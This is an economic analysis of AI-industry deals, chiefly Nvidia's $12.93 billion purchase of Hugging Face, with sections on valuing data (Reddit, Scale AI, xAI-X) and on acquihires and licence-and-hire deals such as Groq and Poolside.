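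The exact price is $12,930,300,000. Cook, in *Hugging Face Easter Egg*, noticed that its first six digits, 129303, are the number of the hugging-face emoji in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. The emoji's code is usually written in base 16 as 1F917, and the conversion confirms the match:

1 × 65,536 + 15 × 4,096 + 9 × 256 + 1 × 16 + 7 = 129,303.

The two sides evidently adjusted the price to fit the joke, so the exact figure doesn't reflect a precise valuation. If they had first agreed on $12.9 billion, the adjustment cost Nvidia $30.3 million, about a fifth of Hugging Face's yearly revenue.

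### The price per user

The $12.93 billion price for Hugging Face works out at about $718 for each of its 18 million users, or $661 without the staff programme. Hugging Face earns about $8 a year per user. The price is about $65,000 for each of the 200,000 companies that use the platform. Each company brings in $750 a year if all the revenue comes from them.

Those prices are high by past standards. InternetNews' *Jostling Numbers* (1998) reported an index of internet companies' market value per user of their sites, which was about $57 that March. CNNMoney (2005) put the average price in recent website purchases at $38 per monthly visitor, just after News Corp. paid $580 million for the parent of MySpace, a social network. Adjusting for inflation would roughly double the 1998 figure and raise the 2005 figure by about 70%. The table adds two later purchases, using the prices and user numbers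 at the time they were announced.

| Deal or index | Price per user | Who counts as a user |
|---|---|---|
| Listed internet companies, 1998 | $57 | Users of the site |
| Websites bought in 2005 | $38 | Visitors in a month |
| WhatsApp, bought by Facebook in 2014 | $42 | People active in a month |
| GitHub, bought by Microsoft in 2018 | $268 | Developers on the platform |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | $718 | Everyone Nvidia describes as using it |

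The deal most similar to Nvidia's is Microsoft's purchase of GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Developers are worth more to a buyer than readers of a website, because they help to choose the software and computers their employers buy. Even so, Nvidia is paying 2.7 times as much per developer as Microsoft did.

Differences in how users are defined also make Hugging Face look cheaper than it is. Nvidia has not said how often Hugging Face's 18 million users visit. If a fifth of them are active in a given month, the price per monthly user is about $3,600. Multihoming, where people use several competing sites, has a similar effect. If Nvidia could reach 60% of the users just as easily through other sites, it is paying about $1,800 for each of the rest.

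Subscriptions from individual users could not justify a price of $718 per user. Even if all 18 million Hugging Face users paid $10 a month, at a 70% margin and 80% retention, each would be worth 84 × 3.5 = $294. Together they would be worth $5.3 billion, less than half the price.

Chip sales could justify it more easily. Subtracting about $0.4 billion for existing customers leaves roughly $12.5 billion to account for. To earn a 12% return on that, Nvidia would need about $1 billion of extra profit next year, or $56 per user, growing 4% a year after that. If it makes $20,000 on each additional AI chip, that is 50,000 chips, or one for every 360 users. This is plausible for a company that sells millions of them a year, but only if the buyers would otherwise have bought a competitor's chips or none.

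### The neutrality problem

Hugging Face works with chips and cloud services that compete with Nvidia's, and Stanciuc thinks this neutrality is a large part of why so many developers and companies use it. As owner, Nvidia could drive away the users it had just bought by steering them towards its own products. But if it treats every chipmaker equally, AMD and Intel get the same access to developers as it does, which makes it harder to see what Nvidia gains for its $12.93 billion.

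Nvidia promised in its announcement to keep Hugging Face open to every model developer, chip and cloud service. Taha (2026) reports in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* that Delangue said he would run it as an independent, neutral platform inside Nvidia.

There is a good argument that keeping the promise removes most of the strategic gain. Nvidia was already Hugging Face's largest contributor of open models and datasets, with more than 500 models on the site, and developers could already use its chips. If nothing changes for developers, they have no obvious reason to change what they buy. The Next Web describes Hugging Face's earlier refusal as an objection to Nvidia's influence over the platform, not an attempt to get a better price. On that view, Nvidia lacked influence, which a truly neutral owner would not use.

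Others think Nvidia gains even if it keeps its word. The portfolio manager Jed Ellerbroek told Axios that Nvidia wants to commoditise the layers of the AI industry around its chips. If more competition among model makers and cloud companies pushes down their prices, customers have more money left for chips. Nvidia would get most of any extra spending without favouring its own products, because it sells most of the chips that AI models run on. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Nears $12.9B Deal for Hugging Face, Escalating AI Ecosystem Strategy* calls the purchase a hedge. Anthropic and OpenAI are investing in other chips, and open models give their customers another choice.

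This argument explains why Nvidia wants open models to succeed, but not why it has to own Hugging Face, which was growing well without it. Ownership matters only if Hugging Face would otherwise have grown more slowly, run short of money or ended up with an owner hostile to Nvidia or to open models.

Some of the information a buyer gains does require ownership. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at Forrester, expects Nvidia to see which models and datasets are becoming popular weeks before the press does, and to use this when designing new chips. But Hugging Face already publishes download counts and a list of trending models, which AMD can read as easily as Nvidia. What companies do inside their paid accounts is private, and they may object to a supplier looking at it.

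The promise also leaves room for subtler favouritism. Hugging Face runs Transformers, a widely used software library that Hartford called the gatekeeper for model releases. He said the library already favours Nvidia because most developers use Nvidia chips, and he expects ownership to strengthen that bias even without any conspiracy. Hugging Face could, for example, make new models work on Nvidia's chips a few weeks before anyone else's. Nvidia promised in its announcement not to require its hardware, but made no commitment on the order in which chips get support, on search rankings or on how long the promise will last.

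How much Nvidia could steer developers depends on how many would leave. If steering raised the profit from each developer by half, it would increase total profit only if fewer than a third of them left. Since developers can use several platforms at once fairly easily, crude steering would probably lose money, and Michael Monaghan of Founder ETFs told Axios that staying neutral is how Nvidia keeps them. Small advantages that few people notice would be much safer. The easier it is for developers to leave, the more believable Nvidia's promise of neutrality is, but the less those developers are worth to the platform's owner.

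### The state of regulatory review

The US Justice Department has asked how Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would affect competition in AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Officials want to know whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution ...", and whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals. The department and Nvidia declined to comment.

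The questions run alongside an investigation of Nvidia's conduct that began under President Biden. According to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese summary of the Reuters report, the investigation also covers Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai, whose software makes AI chips work more efficiently, and SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. Nvidia promised to keep SchedMD's software open as well, so officials will have some evidence of whether it keeps such promises. They are also examining whether Nvidia structured its $20 billion licence-and-hire deal with the chip startup Groq to avoid a merger review. Such an inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and often ends without a lawsuit.

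By 29 October the department had not announced a challenge or a second request, according to 方 (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*. A second request is a formal demand for documents, and the companies cannot complete a merger until they comply and a further waiting period passes. A second request could easily delay the closing beyond the first half of 2027.

The department could also allow the purchase on condition that Nvidia keeps the platform neutral, which would make a promise in a blog post legally binding. Nvidia would lose the gains from quiet favouritism but would still gain from cheaper models and wider use of its chips. If the department blocked the deal, Hugging Face could remain independent or look for another buyer. The best public guide to its price would then be the $7 billion valuation it turned down in 2025, a little over half of what Nvidia has agreed to pay.

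## What buyers pay for data

The data a platform has gathered from developers may be worth something to a buyer even if those developers can easily leave. Hugging Face's public datasets would be a poor reason to pay $12.93 billion, because anyone can download them. The company's private records of what users search for and test are harder to get. How much a buyer should pay for data depends mainly on whether a competitor could get equivalent data elsewhere.

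### What "data" can mean

In some deals, "data" means a collection the company already owns, such as an archive of forum posts or medical images. The owner can license copies to as many customers as it likes, so a rival can often get the same collection without buying the company. Rivals sometimes copy public material without asking. Reddit, a network of discussion forums, sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic had used Reddit's posts without a licence.

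"Data" can also mean the records that users leave as they work, such as which models OpenRouter's customers choose for each task. Companies seldom sell these records, and outsiders can't copy them, but a rival with enough customers will collect similar ones.

For a company like Scale, the asset is the capacity to produce labelled data, meaning examples that people have written, corrected or ranked for training AI. This capacity consists of contractors, software and quality checks. A rival can buy the same service from another supplier or recruit the contractors itself.

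### Why owners share data or hoard it

Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, start from the fact that data is nonrival, meaning that any number of companies can use it at once without using it up. A million labelled images can train ten companies' models as easily as one company's, whereas an engineer can work only one job at a time.

The economy gains when many companies use the same data. An owner may still refuse to sell its data, because a buyer could use it to build a better product and take the owner's customers. Jones and Tonetti also note that large datasets are easier to keep secret than ideas, because ideas leave with staff who change jobs.

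An acquirer that only wants to use some data can usually license it for much less than the price of the company. Buying the company makes sense if the owner refuses to license, or if the acquirer wants to stop others from using the data. Suppose six AI developers would each pay $60 million a year for an archive. At a 12% required return and 4% growth, one licence is worth $60 million / 0.08 = $750 million to the owner, and all six are worth $4.5 billion. A developer that wants the archive to itself has to pay at least $4.5 billion, so keeping out the other five must be worth at least $3.75 billion to it.

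### How much extra data helps

More data of the same kind usually helps less and less. The economist Patrick Bajari and three colleagues measured this with Amazon's weekly sales forecasts. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary of the results, forecasts for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on it, while extra products in the same category made little difference.

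Under a square-root rule, halving the error takes four times as much data. If one year of sales history leaves an avoidable error of 20%, four years leave 10% and sixteen years 5%. A newcomer with a fraction of an established company's data can therefore get fairly close to its accuracy. Bajari and colleagues also found that Amazon's forecasts improved over time for reasons unrelated to the amount of data, probably because its models got better.

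Evidence from search engines is more favourable to large datasets. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) used the same algorithm throughout, from a small search engine called Cliqz, and varied only the amount of past search data it could use. They ran 5,000 queries at twelve levels of data. More data improved the results for rare queries, which made up 74% of traffic. A search engine needs many users to collect data on most unusual queries, whereas any search engine can learn what people want when they type "weather".

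Better results do not necessarily bring more users. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's search logs to estimate the effect of requiring Google to share its click and query data with Microsoft, and concluded that market shares might change only a little. Correcting users' beliefs about Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and making it easier to switch would raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points, which suggests that habit protects Google more than data does.

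A company with more users may still pull ahead through a feedback loop, in which more users produce more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. In Jones and Tonetti's simplest model, output is proportional to D^η, where D is the data a company can use and η measures how much data matters. If η is 0.1, doubling D raises output by 7%. The extra sales generate more data, which brings the total increase in output to a factor of 2^(η/(1 − η)), or a gain of 8%. If η is 0.5, the gain is 41% at first and 100% after feedback. The loop is therefore weak unless the product's quality depends heavily on data.

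It is unclear where AI products fall on this scale. *Echo* (2026), a paper on AI agents that learn from users' corrections, argues that agents in professional use meet unusual requirements that never appear on the public web, which gives their makers a lasting advantage. Records of how programmers use Cursor, for example, capture such requirements. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds in a theoretical model that this kind of learning favours the established supplier, but that customers are harder to keep if they can take their accumulated experience to another model.

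Data also loses value as the world changes. *Valuing Data as an Asset* (Veldkamp 2023) measures the stock of knowledge by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the forecast error. Suppose a company's data lets it estimate demand with an error variance of 4, and demand drifts each month by a random amount with a variance of 1. A month later the error variance is 5, and precision has fallen by a fifth, from 0.25 to 0.2. If the drift had a variance of 4, precision would fall by half.

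*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) argues that data for training AI models does not depreciate. That is plausible for worked solutions to mathematics problems, which stay correct, but much less so for OpenRouter's records of which models customers prefer, because developers replace those models every few months.

### Methods of valuing data

Company accounts rarely help in valuing data, because accounting rules generally give no value to data that a company collects from its own customers. Veldkamp describes several other ways to estimate its value.

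The cost approach values data at what it costs to produce. This is simple to calculate for labelled data, since 100,000 expert answers at $50 each cost $5 million. Customer records are harder to value this way because they are a by-product of sales. Veldkamp suggests looking for the discount that customers receive in exchange for their data. For example, the grocer Whole Foods takes 5–10% off some products for shoppers who link the purchase to their Amazon account. On $100 of such groceries a week, the customer's data would cost $260 to $520 a year, though the discount presumably pays for loyalty too.

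*Pricing the Unpriced Asset* (2026), which proposes a method for putting data on balance sheets, notes that valuing data at cost tends to give a low figure because it leaves out scarcity. But if a rival could recreate the data, the cost and delay of doing so limit the price.

The market approach values data using prices from actual sales. The main objection in Veldkamp's *The Hidden Price of Data* (2025) is that the data on sale is unrepresentative, because most companies won't sell their most valuable data. Buyers are also secretive, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) found almost no estimates of what AI developers spend on data.

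The revenue approach estimates how much less a company would earn without the data. In finance, a researcher can forecast share returns with and without a dataset and compare the errors. An AI developer could similarly train a model with and without a dataset and see how many customers prefer each version, though this is expensive for a large model.

A dataset's value depends heavily on who owns it. Suppose a dataset would raise any developer's revenue by 2%, and its usefulness falls by 30% a year. For a developer with $500 million of revenue and a 45% gross margin, it adds $4.5 million of profit in the first year. At a 12% required return, it is worth 4.5/(0.12 + 0.30) = $10.7 million. For a developer with $50 billion of revenue and the same margin, it is worth $1.07 billion. *Valuing Financial Data* (Farboodi, Singal and colleagues, 2025) finds that investors also value the same financial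 data very differently. A large AI developer can therefore sensibly offer far more for a dataset than it would earn for its current owner.

Two indirect methods estimate the value of data from publicly available figures. The first infers it from what companies pay the staff who manage and analyse data. Using this method, Simona Abis and Veldkamp estimated that the value of data at firms doing financial analysis rose by more than 25% between 2015 and 2018. The second subtracts a company's book value from its stock market value and attributes the difference to data, although that difference also includes brands, patents and other assets missing from the accounts.

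An estimate for the whole economy suggests that the subtraction can be badly misleading. *The Missing Value of Data*, by Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp, puts the value of all data at about 1.5% of GDP. For the United States that would be roughly $450 billion, less than half the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic alone.

### Reddit's licences

Reddit's data licences are a useful market benchmark because the company had to disclose them when it applied to list its shares in February 2024. It had signed contracts that January worth $203 million in total over two to three years, and expected at least $66.4 million of that in 2024. Reuters reported that Google was paying about $60 million a year.

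Reddit had more than 1 billion posts and 16 billion comments at the time, so its data customers were paying about 0.4 cents a year for each item. If the $66.4 million grew by 4% a year indefinitely, it would be worth 66.4/0.08 = $830 million when discounted at 12%. Investors valued the company at $6.4 billion when it listed that March, so the licences would account for about 13% of its value. Most of the rest came from advertising.

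This is probably a low estimate of what the data could earn, since Reddit licensed the same posts to OpenAI a few months later. The price was also similar to that of at least one other deal. The Wall Street Journal reported that its parent company, News Corp, had licensed articles to OpenAI in a deal that could be worth more than $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year.

Licences at these prices could explain multibillion-dollar acquisitions only if many customers want the data or exclusive use is extremely valuable. But the prices are from 2024, and AI developers have far more money now. Private records of how people use AI, which have no public price, may also be worth more per item than licensed archives.

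### Meta and Scale AI

Scale AI had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected about $2 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg. In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in the company. Meta received a 49% stake in non-voting shares, which valued Scale at $29 billion, according to 新浪财经's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). That valuation was about 33 times 2024 revenue and 14.5 times the 2025 forecast.

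Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. Scale said it would do more business with Meta and distribute Meta's $14.3 billion investment to its shareholders, so the money did not fund Scale's growth.

Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, which investors had valued at $13.8 billion a year earlier. At that valuation, the stake would have cost $6.8 billion. The other $7.5 billion paid for a year's growth, Wang and the colleagues who went with him, and closer access to Scale's services. PYMNTS's *Meta Facing Pressure to Show It Can Monetize AI Creations* (2026) describes the whole sum as the cost of bringing in Wang and his team. If Meta had mainly wanted data, it could have remained a Scale customer.

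Scale's other large customers soon began to leave. Within days, Reuters reported that Google intended to cut ties. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, a tenth of Scale's expected revenue. Reuters also reported that Microsoft and xAI were pulling back. OpenAI confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale, though it had started doing so before the Meta deal.

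Scale's customers had good reason to worry about Meta's investment, because the tasks a developer sends to a labelling company reveal what its models do badly and what it plans to teach them next. Scale promised to protect this information, and Meta's shares carried no voting rights. But Wang is now both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer.

About a month after the deal, Scale cut roughly 14% of its staff. Its interim chief executive, Jason Droege, told employees that the company had expanded its generative AI work too quickly, so the departing customers were not the only cause. Scale also already faced strong competition. Surge AI, a labelling company with no outside investment, had more revenue than Scale in 2024, at over $1 billion, according to Reuters.

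Customers could therefore replace Scale quickly, which is strong evidence that labelling capacity was not scarce. However, the valuation of one alternative, Mercor, which recruits experts to train AI models, rose from $2 billion in February 2025 to $10 billion in October. Some of that increase may reflect customers leaving Scale, but demand for expert-written training data was growing anyway.

Scale has since moved towards building AI applications for large companies and governments. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, reported in July that this business was on track to overtake the data business within 18 months. Scale's customers now include the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic and the US defence department, as well as Meta.

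In early December 2026, Scale laid off dozens of people from the team that serves leading AI developers, but said it was still investing in that business (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*). Faisal lists OpenAI and Google among the team's customers, so Scale may have kept or won back some of their work.

Scale is aiming for just over $1 billion of revenue in 2026, about half of what it had expected for 2025 before the deal. The $29 billion valuation is still the latest public one. At Ansari's median multiple for AI acquisitions, 7.4, revenue of $1 billion would make Scale worth $7.4 billion and Meta's stake $3.6 billion. Meta would have paid the other $10.7 billion for everything else it got from the deal. This estimate is rough, since Scale's applications business might be worth a higher multiple, but it suggests that the purchase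 itself reduced the value of what Meta was buying.

Meta still needed labelled data after buying its stake in Scale. A year later, Stan (2026) reported in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* that Meta had drafted elite engineers to label data, which infuriated many of them. Using such expensive staff would make little sense if Scale's contractors could have done the same work, so the scarce input may have been the engineers' own expertise.

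### The merger of xAI and X

Elon Musk announced in March 2025 that xAI had used its shares to buy X, the social network formerly called Twitter. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X's shares at $33 billion. Adding X's $12 billion of debt gives an enterprise value of $45 billion, about 17 times X's reported 2024 revenue of $2.7 billion. Musk said the two companies would "combine the data, models, compute, distribution and talent".

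xAI did not need the merger to get X's data, a stream of posts on current events that an AI model can use to answer questions about the news. xAI's chatbot, Grok, had used X's posts since 2023. In June 2025 X banned developers from using its posts to train AI models, which made the data harder for rivals to obtain, but X could have done that as an independent company.

Past licensing income gives a rough value for Twitter's data. In 2021, its last full year as a listed company, Twitter earned $572 million from data licensing and other sources besides advertising. Even if all of that was profit from data and grew by 4% a year, it would be worth about $7.2 billion to a buyer seeking a 12% annual return, or 16% of the $45 billion. X's advertising, subscriptions and access to hundreds of millions of potential Grok users would have to account for the rest.

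The price is also weak evidence of what an outside buyer would pay, because Musk controlled both companies and no one else could bid. Six months earlier, the fund manager Fidelity had valued its shares in X at a level that implied the whole company was worth less than $10 billion.

xAI paid in its own shares, so the price depended on its $80 billion valuation. X's shareholders received 33/113, or 29%, of the combined company. If xAI was worth only $40 billion and X was worth $33 billion, that 29% was worth about $21 billion, and X's shareholders sold for less than X was worth. Musk and many of the other investors owned shares in both companies, so gains on their xAI shares would have offset part of that loss.

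## What buyers pay for engineers and researchers

Meta's purchase of a stake in Scale also brought it Alexandr Wang and several colleagues, and some buyers spend billions mainly to get people. An acquihire is a purchase made for staff, and most are small. In *The AI Acqui-Hire Wave*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) counts about 5,700 purchases of AI companies from 2020 to 2025, only 21% of them with a published price. Tunguz interprets the rest as small teams joining larger companies. That is plausible, but a missing price is weak evidence of why a company was bought.

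### Why buy a team

Staff can resign the day after a sale. In California, home to many AI startups, courts do not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. A buyer could therefore offer each engineer a job without paying the startup's investors.

*Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020) gives several reasons for buying a whole team. People who have worked together for years are often more productive than the same people apart. When a group of inventors or founders unexpectedly loses a member, the others' work suffers for a long time. Outsiders also find it hard to tell who did what, so a company that recruits individuals may pick the wrong ones.

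Much of what an AI team knows has never been written down. Engineers remember which training runs failed and why, and each remembers a different part. They cannot legally take the startup's code to a new employer, but if the buyer acquires or licenses the code, they can continue their work from where they stopped.

Buying a team is also quicker than hiring one. Suppose a company needs 100 engineers and can recruit five a month, so the average position stays empty for about ten months. If each engineer would add $2 million of profit a year, the delay costs about $170 million, or $1.7 million per engineer. Speed alone would justify paying $55 million per engineer, roughly what Nvidia paid in one recent deal, only if each added $66 million of profit a year.

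Paying the investors also benefits the founders and the buyer. The law professors John Coyle and Gregg Polsky argued in *Acqui-Hiring* (2013) that founders who walk out on their investors damage their reputations and may struggle to raise money again. A sale lets them leave on good terms. It also settles who owns the technology, so the buyer is less likely to be sued over it.

A buyer may also want a team to keep it from a competitor, just as an incumbent may buy a patent. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023) shows in a theoretical model that this motive can put people in the wrong jobs. Suppose a startup is worth $1 billion on its own, and each of two rivals would gain $700 million from hiring its team and lose $500 million if the other did. Either rival would pay up to $1.2 billion, so the startup sells, although its staff are worth less to the buyer than to the startup.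 A high price for a team can therefore reflect competition for scarce people without showing that they will be more productive after the sale.

### How the money is split

Because investors have a right to be repaid first, founders and staff may get little for their shares. A buyer can also decide how much to pay for the company and how much to promise the people it wants to keep.

Suppose a startup has raised $100 million. Its investors own 40% of the shares, its founders 40%, and its current and former staff 20%. A buyer will spend $270 million in total. The table compares two ways of dividing the money.

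| Recipient | $150 million for the company, $120 million in retention awards | $100 million for the company, $170 million in retention awards |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | $100 million | $100 million |
| Founders, for their shares | $33 million | nothing |
| Current and former staff, for their shares | $17 million | nothing |
| People who join the buyer and stay | $120 million | $170 million |

The investors take their $100 million back in both cases, because their 40% share of $150 million would be only $60 million. The buyer spends the same amount, but in the second case an engineer who left the startup last year, or whom the buyer does not want, gets nothing. Founders, who also negotiate the sale, can usually make up the difference through their own awards.

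The venture capital firm Founder Collective argues in *The Rise of Reverse Acquihires* that deals made to hire a startup's staff have made employees' shares more like lottery tickets, with many employees getting no payout even when the startup appears to have succeeded. It says early investors often still do very well, while later investors get flatter but more predictable returns.

### How retention awards work

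Kim reports that staff of acquired startups typically receive shares that vest over three or four years, so the staff gain full ownership in stages. Many schedules start with a one-year cliff, before which nothing vests.

If a $4 million award vests over four years with a one-year cliff, an engineer who resigns after eleven months gets nothing, and one who waits another month gets $1 million. After that, about $83,000 vests each month. A competitor that wants to hire the engineer after six months has to replace the full $4 million, but after three years it has to replace only $1 million. The award therefore gives engineers less reason to stay as they learn more about the buyer's business.

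Share awards to staff protect the buyer because employees who leave forfeit their unvested shares. The buyer can't recover what it paid investors, even if the whole team resigns. In the Hugging Face deal, staff awards are at most 8% of the price, so the buyer would still bear most of the cost if many employees left.

Buyers can also turn the staff's existing shares into a retention award. When Nvidia made its deal with the chip startup Groq in December 2025, Axios reported that departing staff would receive cash for their vested shares and Nvidia stock that vests over time for the rest. The press reported a price of $20 billion, but The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) cites $17 billion from Nvidia's annual report, made up of $13 billion at closing and $4 billion within a year. The $3 billion difference could be the stock that staff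 have to earn by staying, though Nvidia has not confirmed this.

### How a licence-and-hire deal works

Groq's deal was not a purchase of the company. It followed a pattern that large technology companies have used since 2024:

1. The startup licenses its technology to the buyer. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the startup can still use the technology and license it to others.
2. The buyer offers jobs to the people it wants, often including the founders, who resign from the startup and sign new contracts.
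3. The startup passes most of the fee on to its shareholders.
4. The people left behind keep the company, its customers and its debts, sometimes under new managers.

Buyers who license a startup's technology and hire its staff, instead of acquiring the company, probably do so mainly to avoid a merger review. In the United States, companies have to notify the authorities of large mergers and wait before completing them. The rules generally treat an exclusive licence as the purchase of an asset, but they do not treat a non-exclusive licence that way, and they do not cover ordinary hiring.

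Nvidia skipped the wait with Groq, signing the agreement in December 2025 and paying the first $13 billion by the end of its financial year on 25 January. It agreed to buy Hugging Face in September 2026 but doesn't expect to complete the purchase until the first half of 2027. A long wait is especially risky when a buyer wants staff, because competitors can approach them in the meantime.

The buyer also leaves behind the startup's leases, contracts and legal disputes, but this protection has limits. Google licensed technology from Character.AI, whose users chat with artificial characters, and hired its founders in August 2024. A mother whose teenage son had died by suicide after using the service sued both companies that October. A judge allowed the claims against Google to proceed in May 2025, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

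### Five deals compared

Tunguz gives prices of $650 million for Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, and $2.5 billion for Character.AI. The Wall Street Journal put the Character.AI price at $2.7 billion. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) draws on a letter that Poolside, which trains AI models for programming, sent to its investors. The staff numbers for the three earlier deals come from press reports and are approximate.

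| Deal | Price | Who moved | What was left | Price per person who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Two founders and most of about 70 staff | A smaller company selling AI to businesses | $9 million or more |
| Google–Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.5–2.7 billion | Both founders and others, about 30 in all | The chat service and about 100 staff | $83–90 million |
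| Google–Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Both founders and others, about 40 in all | The product, its customers and about 250 staff | $60 million |
| Nvidia–Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion, or $20 billion in press reports | The founder and most of the staff | A cloud service for running AI models | Number of staff not published |
| Nvidia–Poolside, August 2026 | $6 billion | Job offers to 109 staff | All three founders and the rest of the company | $55 million if all 109 accept |

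The Poolside deal is unusual because the founders are staying. Nvidia is also investing $1 billion in the company, valuing it at $12 billion before the new money. 杨 notes in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工* that this valuation excludes the licence fee. Existing shareholders will therefore receive $6 billion and still own shares that Nvidia values at $12 billion, in a company that is losing over a hundred staff. Poolside told investors that the deal is "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire".

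Groq's shareholders did less well from the remaining business, which Dina reports was worth $3.5 billion in an August 2026 funding round that included Nvidia. Investors had valued the whole company at $6.9 billion in September 2025. Nvidia's $17 billion payment and that $3.5 billion add up to about three times the earlier valuation, with most of the increase coming from the payment. Poolside's $12 billion valuation is harder to trust than one set by outside investors, because Nvidia agreed it together with the licence and benefits if Poolside looks like a healthy independent company.

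### Why a revenue multiple means little here

In a licence-and-hire deal, the startup usually keeps its customers and their payments, so the buyer gets little or no revenue to set against the price.

Windsurf shows the problem clearly because two buyers divided it. Google paid $2.4 billion for a licence and about 40 people. Days later Cognition, which makes an AI programming agent, reportedly paid about $250 million for the rest, including a business with $82 million of annual recurring revenue. Cognition's price was about 3 times revenue, slightly below Ansari's median for private software companies. Google's price would be 29 times the same revenue, but Google received none of that revenue. The two payments together were about 32 times revenue, and only this multiple can fairly be compared with an ordinary acquisition because it covers the whole company.

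The price per person avoids this difficulty, but it counts a leading researcher and a new graduate equally and treats the whole payment as payment for staff. Nvidia also received Poolside's Model Factory, the software that the startup used to build its models. In its accounts, Nvidia attributed only $2.5 billion of the Groq price, about 15%, to technology, and accounting rules do not let a buyer list staff as a separate asset. If the Model Factory were worth 15% of the Poolside fee, about $47 million per person would remain.

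The $6 billion does not go to the engineers either. Poolside intends to distribute it to its investors by the end of 2027. Staff who own shares should get part of it, and Nvidia will pay the people it hires separately. Recruiting one person can also be expensive. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered the researcher Matt Deitke about $250 million over four years. But that offer was for one sought-after person, and all of the money would go to him.

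The $6 billion is therefore hard to explain as payment for people who were free to leave. If engineers are scarce, competition should raise their own pay, since they can take their skills elsewhere. Investors can charge only for what the engineers cannot take with them, such as the software, permission to use it, and cooperation in moving the whole group at once. Nvidia may also have valued its continuing relationship with Poolside, whose open models encourage people to buy chips, or it may have overpaid.

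Nvidia can afford to have overpaid. To earn a 12% return over four years on $55 million per engineer, it needs each engineer to add about $18 million a year in profit after their pay, or about $2 billion a year for all 109. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $96.2 billion by July 2026, and $2 billion is about 0.5% of a year's revenue at that rate. The technology can also pay off quickly. Nvidia said in August that the Groq 3 LPX, an accelerator built on Groq's technology, was in full production, eight months after the deal.

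### What regulators have done

The US Justice Department opened its inquiry into the Groq deal soon after Nvidia announced it and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, reports that the department could seek fines but is unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal. A case would be hard to win because merger law applies mainly when a company gets a new controlling owner, and Groq did not get one. Officials would have to argue that the licence and the hiring together worked as a merger.

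Nvidia can answer that Groq still exists, may license its chips to anyone, and has staff who are free to work elsewhere. Stanciuc points out that all of this can be true even if Groq can no longer compete as it did. A company spokesperson told Reuters that the deal showed the American system "working as designed".

In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection, which combined a licence with a round of hiring, was a merger it could review. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong enough competitor for its loss to matter. Germany's Federal Cartel Office also considered the deal a merger that November, but could not review it because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

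So far, US agencies have mostly studied such arrangements. An FTC staff report (2025) warned that partnerships between AI developers and large cloud companies could affect competitors' access to engineers and computing. Hoppe (2026), in *Can Your Deal Withstand Heightened FTC and DOJ “Killer Acquisition” Scrutiny?*, writes that officials once gave little attention to purchases of AI startups, many of which were too small to report, but increasingly suspect that buyers want to remove a competitor. If the agencies begin to treat licence-and-hire deals as mergers, buyers will lose the speed they now pay for, and prices for teams should fall.

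### Whether bought staff stay

A team is worth a high price only if enough of it stays. The largest study of whether teams stay, by J. Daniel Kim of the Wharton School, first circulated as *Predictable Exodus* (2019). Kim argues that job applicants choose their employer, whereas most staff of an acquired startup have no say in who buys it.

The 2020 version of the study uses US Census records on 3,700 high-tech startups, all less than ten years old, that other companies bought between 1990 and 2011. Kim followed 230,000 of their employees, leaving out founders and the earliest staff, and compared them with 1.6 million regular recruits who joined the same buyers in the same year. Some comparisons matched each acquired worker with a recruit of the same gender and similar age and pay. The results include only people who worked for the buyer for at least two quarters, which excludes the roughly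 10% who never really joined.

Within a year of the purchase, 34% of the acquired staff had left, compared with 12% of the recruits. The gap then narrowed, and over three years acquired staff were about 15% more likely to leave than recruits. Those who stayed through the first year had probably found that the new job suited them.

Kim then tested whether a clash between the two companies caused the departures. Kim classed a startup and its buyer as mismatched if, before the purchase, people who resigned from the startup were more likely to join other young companies than people who resigned from the buyer were. In mismatched purchases, the gap in departures between acquired staff and recruits was about 50% larger in the first year and about 140% larger by the third. Mismatch made almost no difference among the recruits, who had chosen the employer.

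Among acquired staff, the best-paid quarter left at a higher rate than the others, although high earners are usually less likely to resign. The difference appeared only from the second year. Kim suggests that they may have waited for part of their shares to vest. If so, share awards delay the departure of the most valuable people but do not prevent it.

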